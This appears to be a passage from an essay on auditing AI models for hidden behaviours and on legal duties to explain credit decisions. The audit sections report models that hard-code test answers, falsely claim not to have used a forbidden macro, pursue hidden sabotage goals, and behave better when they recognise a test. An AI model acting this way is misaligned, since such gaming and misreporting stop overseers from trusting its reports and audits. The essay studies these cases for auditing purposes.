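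A tool can also distract investigators from methods that work. Investigators who read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with ordinary chat. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that investigators with ordinary chat almost never raised. This made some behaviours easier to find and others harder. They found the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering models towards honesty hindered investigators more, because the models often admitted to faults they did not have.

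Third, investigators may not recognise what the evidence points to. One model wrote code that produced the expected answers to known tests when it couldn't solve the problem. The SAE returned a directly relevant feature, for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but Haiku then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Investigators also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described one model's enthusiasm growing over a conversation, and investigators mistook this for sycophancy.

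An explanation tool can therefore be accurate and still add nothing to an audit. The gap also makes AuditBench a weak test of the tools' potential, since a better investigator might have followed up on the programming feature. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as investigators improve. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is far less capable than the best models of late 2026, but AuditBench has no results for a stronger one, so it is unclear which tools would benefit most.

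### What planted behaviours leave untested

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow topic changes a small and easily interpreted part of its activations. A flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely across the activations. The main results also come from a single base model, although the researchers released versions of a smaller one, Qwen 3 14B.

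The gain from white-box tools on the easiest group may also be inflated. The researchers tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including six of the 14 in that group. One of those six, the model that opposed AI regulation, is the best example of SAEs helping. None of the 12 came from the two groups with stronger reluctance, and white-box tools did worse than ordinary chat on both.

AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. Every model has a planted behaviour, and only one of the investigator's 10 guesses needs to match it. A real auditor must also avoid wrongly flagging a sound model, and a report with one correct finding and nine false ones would be of little help.

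### Audits before release

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested for false alarms. They applied a light version of Anthropic's own pre-release audit to five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. They did not train the saboteurs to hide the sabotage from an audit. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

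The automated agent's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always noted the sabotage, but they were lost among thousands of other summaries, and the researcher recovered the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. In one of them, the model openly mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic in its chain of thought. Reading a chain of thought requires no access to activations and can be very useful to an auditor when a model does not try to conceal its aims. The experiment provides little evidence about models that do conceal them.

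Internal analysis has contributed to several published audits of models without deliberately planted flaws. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations and found that it represented the user as a native speaker of another language, often before any plausible clue had appeared. They guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data. Auditors had already noticed the behaviour, but internal analysis led the researchers to its cause, which they could confirm without trusting the descriptions.

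The evidence was harder to confirm in the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which its written output never mentioned. In a separate experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and converted the edit back into activations, which made the model much more likely to give an odd number. This shows that the descriptions can capture what drives an answer, which offers some support for the account of Mythos Preview's motive but doesn't verify it.

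### Models that recognise a test

Auditors have also used internal analysis to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In the clearest example of a changed result, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0 percent of cases in an evaluation, but in 8 percent after researchers suppressed the activity that represented awareness of being tested (*Balancing Rigor and Utility*). If the second figure is closer to how the model behaves in ordinary use, the first was falsely reassuring. But suppressing internal activity can also disrupt a model in other ways, so the increase alone doesn't prove that test awareness had been preventing the misaligned behaviour.

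Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied things that should affect that belief. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned testing more often on evaluations than in ordinary use, and more often when the researchers steered the model towards test awareness. They tended to mention it less when the prompts were more realistic. This is a sensible substitute for ground truth, but it shows only that the measure moves in the right direction.

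The measure detected awareness of being tested that the model did not express. The researchers applied it to 50 random tokens in each response. It flagged 4 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's use of its coding tool, which they took as the noise level. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested in its written output. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. It found no sign of awareness even in tokens next to the written suspicion.

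Anthropic has since applied analysis of model internals to whole sets of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how this was done for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its choices. The score was high enough to connect awareness to a specific choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

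cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how those choices changed. Awareness might have made the model behave better in most of the 43 percent, or it might have had mixed effects. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

Auditors can measure the size of such an effect directly by changing the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, fell from 34 to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single artificial task. An auditor would want both kinds of measurement, because the prompt change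 shows how much behaviour depends on being told about a test, while the internal scores suggest how often a model works it out for itself.

### How much access auditors need

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and read its answers. Auditors can't try every possible input, so the results of a black-box audit depend on which inputs they choose. A developer who knows those inputs could correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors with only black-box access also can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the filters around it, and explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable.

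Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, plus what they call outside-the-box access to training data, documentation and the developer's internal findings. To address concerns about leaks, they suggest that auditors could run any analysis on the developer's systems without being able to copy the weights.

Others defend black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. It points out that the results of black-box audits show how the system behaves in practice and don't depend on how the model works inside. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by mathbabe, who does such audits for a living, dismisses the paper by Casper and colleagues as the work of academics writing about a job mostly done outside academia.

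The auditing games support Casper and colleagues' conclusion, but only part of their reasoning. The team that could only query the model failed in the hidden-objective exercise, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. However, the most useful forms of extra access in these studies were often training data and freedom to change the format of the conversation. The best tools in AuditBench don't read activations, but they need more control over the model than an ordinary chat window provides. "Black-box" therefore covers a wide range of access, and an auditor with the most permissive kind may do better than one with SAEs.

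Outside auditors currently get much less access than Casper and colleagues recommend. Charnock and colleagues found that auditors often have only black-box access, and some work without the model at all. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the developers' own published reports. Such a comparison can show whether a report is clear and complete, but not whether the model has a flaw that the developer missed.

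Outsiders sometimes test models directly. Anthropic reports that the evaluator METR tested Claude Fable 5.1, and that its findings were consistent with the company's view of how far the model could automate AI research. Auditors can often test a capability like this by setting tasks. A hidden motive is harder to test from outside, and GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* warns that even users who experience a violation, such as manipulation, may not notice it.

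### Why two clean audits may not be equivalent

Suppose that 20 percent of models have a hidden flaw, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds an existing flaw with probability $s$, the chance that a model still has one after a clean result is

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.2\,(1-s)}{0.2\,(1-s) + 0.8}.$$

At AuditBench's overall success rates, that chance is about 14 percent after an audit by ordinary chat and about 10 percent after one with the best black-box tool. Two reports of "no hidden behaviour found" would therefore justify different levels of confidence.

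Knowing which tool the auditors used is not enough to correct for this. Continuing plain text found about 85 percent of the behaviours planted with documents but, judging from the overall average of 58.0 percent, only about 31 percent of those planted with conversations. A clean result would leave a 4 percent chance of a flaw in the first case and a 15 percent chance in the second, and an auditor doesn't know which case a new model resembles more. Effort also matters, since pooling many runs raised the success rate from 13 to 42 percent in the hidden-objective game.

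Casper and colleagues conclude that audit results can't be interpreted unless auditors disclose their access and methods. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for disclosing an audit's background, its main design choices and the reasons for them. Such a record would show that two audits differed, but it wouldn't make their results comparable. Both auditors would have to test their methods on the same models with planted flaws, and the resulting success rates would still apply only to similar flaws.

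## Do explanations meet what laws and official guides require?

An audit examines a whole model, while many legal duties to explain concern one decision about one person, such as a refused loan. People often confuse three duties that a bank may have: to document how its system works and how well it performs, to give a rejected applicant reasons, and to show that those reasons are accurate. A bank can document its system well without telling an applicant why it turned her down, and it can give her clear reasons that are wrong. The American, European and Japanese texts discussed here cover documentation and reasons in some detail, but none sets a test for whether an explanation is accurate.

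### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a federal rule called Regulation B implements it. According to Shanklin and colleagues, these adverse action notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help applicants learn where they fell short or spot an error in their records.

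*Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". When a scoring system made the decision, the notice can cite only factors in that system and can't leave out any that was a principal reason. The lender has to give the real reason even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of a car. So an explanation has to be faithful even when that makes it less plausible.

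Listing the factors that lowered an applicant's credit score is not enough either, because the score is only one input to the lender's decision.

In other ways the duty is light. A notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" will do. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders can also choose their method. The interpretation gives two examples, which compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average either for applicants at or just above the passing score, or for all applicants. These can disagree, as in this invented case:

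| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the passing score | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Share of available credit in use | 15 | 18 | 30 |

Under the first method, the main reason is credit history, with a shortfall of 10 points compared with 3 for use of available credit. Under the second, the main reason is use of available credit, with a shortfall of 15 points compared with 12 for credit history. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore lawfully give the same applicant different main reasons.

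### The Wells Fargo procedure

Finding the reasons is easy when a model just adds up points, but in most machine-learning models the factors interact. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a method for such models. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It works like this:

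1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Group related inputs into factors that a notice could name, such as credit history.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value for the switch from the reference's values to the applicant's.
4. Name the factors with the largest values.

The score is the log-odds of default, $f = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the borrower will default. If $x$ is the applicant and $r$ the reference, the procedure calculates ordinary Shapley values for

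$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{-S}) - f(r),$$

where the factors in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The results, called baseline Shapley values, add up to $f(x) - f(r)$, the full gap between the two profiles.

Nair and colleagues rejected LIME for this purpose because the applicant and the reference may be far apart, and a linear model fitted around one may be wrong about the other. Standard SHAP needs averages over the data, whereas baseline Shapley needs only the model's scores for mixtures of the two profiles. With ten factors, there are 1,024 mixtures. If the model is a sum of functions of two factors each, 180 evaluations are enough, four for each of the 45 pairs.

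The values always add up exactly. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that this shows only that they account for the chosen comparison. It doesn't show that the reference was suitable or, when a factor covers several fields, which field to name in the notice. For example, a high value for revolving credit could come from a high balance or a low limit.

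Grouping can also change the ranking. Suppose that a high credit-card balance, a low card limit and a short credit history raise the log-odds by 3, but only when all three occur. If we treat them as three separate factors, each gets 1, so the balance and limit total 2. If we group the balance and limit first, the group and the short history each get 1.5. A fourth factor that gets 1.75 would rank below the balance and limit in the first calculation and above them in the second.

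### What the setting can and can't justify

Shanklin and colleagues used the procedure as a test case for their faithfulness functional, which separates a metric into its component choices. They rewrote the bank's ranking as a faithfulness metric and asked which of the metric's choices the legal setting supports.

They find good reasons to use a reference applicant close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who just passed. The CFPB's first example makes that comparison, which also gives applicants more information about what they needed to qualify. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, and discuss using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. They warn that this point depends on a boundary estimated from data, and that a different reference for every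 applicant may be hard to explain to customers. Their illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

How to treat interactions remains unsettled. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only in combination:

| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if the applicant fixes only this factor |
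|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice that gives two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, although fixing either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the credit use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone has the opposite problem. Suppose the model adds 4 if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Fixing only one changes nothing, so this ranking gives each factor 0, while baseline Shapley gives each 2.

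Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the Shapley ranking is justified only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the gap, which Regulation B does not specify. The problem is less serious than the example suggests, since a notice with four reasons would name all four factors. Because fixing each factor alone takes only one extra run per factor, a lender could also calculate both rankings and look more closely at any factor that ranks high on just one.

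### After the 2025 withdrawal and the 2026 rule

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular confirming that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty as other lenders to give accurate reasons. In 2023, it issued a second circular on the notices that give these reasons. The bureau withdrew both in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. In April 2026, it published a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice that looked neutral could count as discrimination because of its effects on a protected group.

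Neither step removed the duty to give reasons. Shanklin and colleagues report that the 2026 rule left the notification requirements and the ban on disparate treatment in place, and that the statute and the official interpretation are unaffected. Lenders no longer have an explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, but the text that the statement explained still applies.

The change may even make accurate reasons more important. An investigator can measure a policy's effects on different groups from outcomes alone. But disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, so the lender's actual reasons matter more. A notice that gives an innocent reason could hide them.

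### When a language model drafts or decides

In the simplest case, a scoring model refuses the application and a language model only writes the letter. The reasons in the letter must still match the factors the scoring model used. The language model could add a detail that was not among them, such as a recent change of job. To prevent this, the lender can compare the letter with the list of factors or insert fixed wording for each reason.

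Giving the required reasons is harder if the language model reads the application and recommends a refusal. The official interpretation doesn't mention language models. For decisions based on judgement rather than scoring, it requires reasons that relate to what "the person making the decision" reviewed. A loan officer who reads only a model's summary could honestly report the factors in that summary, even though the model's choice of what to include may have decided the outcome.

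Many lenders might use both a scorecard and a language model. The interpretation is more specific about where the reasons must come from when a lender combines a scorecard with a judgemental review. If an applicant passes the scorecard but fails the review, the reasons must come from the review, even if the scorecard used the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band and the review leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from both. Applied to a language model that conducts the review, these rules would prevent the lender from taking its reasons from the scorecard alone.

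It also could not safely copy the model's own explanation, because a model may leave out something that changed its answer. It could instead change one field at a time and run the model again, or calculate baseline Shapley values. With ten fields, the Shapley values again require 1,024 mixtures, each run several times if the model's answers vary. Some mixtures would be odd, such as a surgeon's salary with a student's job history, and a language model might react to the contradiction itself.

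These tests can support a claim that income was a principal reason. It is much harder to show that the notice omits no other principal reason. A scorecard can't use a factor that isn't in it, but a language model can respond to anything in the text, including the applicant's name or writing style. Lenders can reduce this problem by giving the model fewer inputs and testing whether it responds to any that nobody intended it to use.

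### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, who supply an AI system, and deployers, who use it. Article 13 mainly requires providers of high-risk systems to document them. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, and must supply instructions for use.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people affected by certain decisions the right to obtain from the AI system's deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

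Neither article includes a metric or a test that an explanation must pass. "Clear" means that someone can easily follow the explanation, but a false explanation can also be clear. "Meaningful" probably rules out an empty answer, but it doesn't establish how closely the main elements must match what the model computed. A bank might say that a risk score was the decisive element. That could be true, but the applicant still wouldn't know what produced the score.

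An explanation's accuracy is harder to check when the model's provider and deployer are different organizations. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, the provider supplies information through the Article 13 instructions but doesn't answer requests from affected people. A bank that rents a language model through a black-box interface would therefore have to provide the explanation without being able to examine the model's activations.

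The dates changed in July 2026, when the Union adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended *Article 113*, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the sections that contain Article 13 apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the later date. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, gives August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

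It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. The exceptions in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* don't include it, so as worded it has applied since August 2026. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A rejected applicant could argue that the right already exists, and a bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The applicant's reading fits the literal text better, but I don't expect deployers to accept it without a ruling.

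### Standards that are not ready

Technical standards could supply the test that the articles lack, because the AI Act relies on them to turn general duties into specifications that a provider can follow. However, the standards are late. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, cites this delay as one reason why compliance has been more burdensome than expected. It also mentions delays in setting up national bodies and procedures for assessing whether systems conform.

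Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that without reliable, standard metrics it will be hard to ensure that systems comply with rules such as Article 13. They worry especially about manipulation, because evaluators can adjust the settings of many metrics until a favoured method does well, and developers can optimise an explanation for one metric without making it more accurate. They call for metrics that resist tampering and for separate benchmarks in fields such as healthcare and finance.

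A standard that fixed the settings in advance would remove some of this freedom, but it would not show that the chosen metric measures accuracy. A poor metric would give providers an official score to cite even if their explanations were inaccurate. Seth and Sankarapu also want metrics based partly on human judgement, which is a reasonable way to test whether an explanation is clear but can't show whether it is faithful.

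### Japan's evaluation guide

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) is a reference for companies that develop or provide AI systems, and it has a section on explainability. Its aim is that people can confirm the basis for an output "to a technically reasonable extent". Version 1.10, in English, suggests that evaluators check two things:

- If the system has a function for showing the basis of its output, such as its internal operation or its sources, does that basis appear when they enter various test data?
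- If the system reasons in steps, can it present those steps to the user?

Both check whether an explanation is available, so a system that always displayed invented reasoning would pass. The section also says that showing the basis for an output makes it more convincing and reduces distrust. This describes plausibility, and a persuasive false explanation could have the same effects.

Version 1.20, published in Japanese in July 2026, keeps both checks and adds two for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Evaluators should check whether the company can obtain the agent's chain of thought, and whether it can detect changed goals, lost information or false statements that enter during a long chain of reasoning and then stop the agent, run the step again or pass the problem to a person. The second check is more demanding because somebody has to examine what the reasoning contains,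 but it doesn't test whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision.

The new version does recognise that agents may deliberately give false answers and mislead users. One of its notes acknowledges an argument that companies should not collect or store chains of thought at all, for safety reasons. As a compromise, the note suggests encrypting the stored text and decrypting it to look for the cause when an agent departs from its goal. This would preserve evidence for investigators, but they would still have to decide how far to trust it.

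The chapter on technical methods doesn't fill the gap, because none of its methods is specific to explanations and it names no faithfulness metric. It covers automated tools, including rules that search for forbidden text and language models used as judges, as well as red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a malicious user might. It also mentions benchmarks, checklists and inspection of logs and settings. For agents, version 1.20 adds a review of the design documents and trials in a realistic environment, for example to confirm that a person can stop the agent. A separate section on verifiability covers documentation more concretely, with evaluators checking for system cards, model cards, data cards and proper logs.

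### Can current methods satisfy financial regulators?

Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that explanations of large language models can't meet regulatory requirements. They examine six regulatory frameworks, including the EU AI Act, American rules, and rules from the financial authorities of Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong. They call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater" and want either major advances in interpretability or limits on where firms can use these models.

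They argue that exact SHAP values are impractical at the token level, that LIME can rank features differently when rerun on the same input, and that models' written reasoning often omits what influenced their outputs. For the last claim, they cite experiments in which only 1 of 426 biased outputs mentioned the source of the bias.

The law may require adequate reasons rather than a full causal account of the model. The text of the American rules on credit denials strongly supports this reading. A notice can list a few factors without explaining how they worked, and the lender can choose among methods that sometimes disagree. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also requires an explanation of only the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

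The reply answers the argument about SHAP quite well. A notice lists factors rather than tokens, so a lender with ten fields needs only about a thousand mixtures. The calculation becomes impractical again if the application is a long free-text file with no natural division into factors.

It deals less well with LIME's instability. A small change in ranking may not matter if the same four factors appear in the notice both times. If a second run produces different factors, at least one notice has probably left out a principal reason, or so many factors have similar weight in the model that a short list is misleading. Lenders could average many runs to get a stable list, but it can still be wrong.

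The argument about written reasoning still holds despite the reply, because even a short list of reasons has to be true. The figure that Guo and colleagues cite is somewhat pessimistic. In Young's more recent hint tests, open-weight reasoning models acknowledged the hint about 70 percent of the time, according to one judge. But a lender owes accurate reasons to every rejected applicant, so a 30 percent omission rate would be unacceptable even if it were much lower than before.

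"Cannot satisfy" is therefore too strong as a general claim about the law. A convincing narrower claim is that a lender has no reliable way to show that its notices are accurate if it uses a language model to make decisions from free text and then reports the reasons the model generates.

Guo and colleagues also consider hybrid systems as a counterargument. In one such design, a language model would extract figures such as income and debts from an applicant's documents, and a simple scorecard would make the decision. The lender could then state exactly which factors the scorecard used. The language model could still misread a payslip, but an applicant who learned that income was the reason could ask to see the figure and correct it. However, the lender could no longer use the language model to assess information that doesn't fit into the scorecard, and that may have been its reason for wanting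 one.
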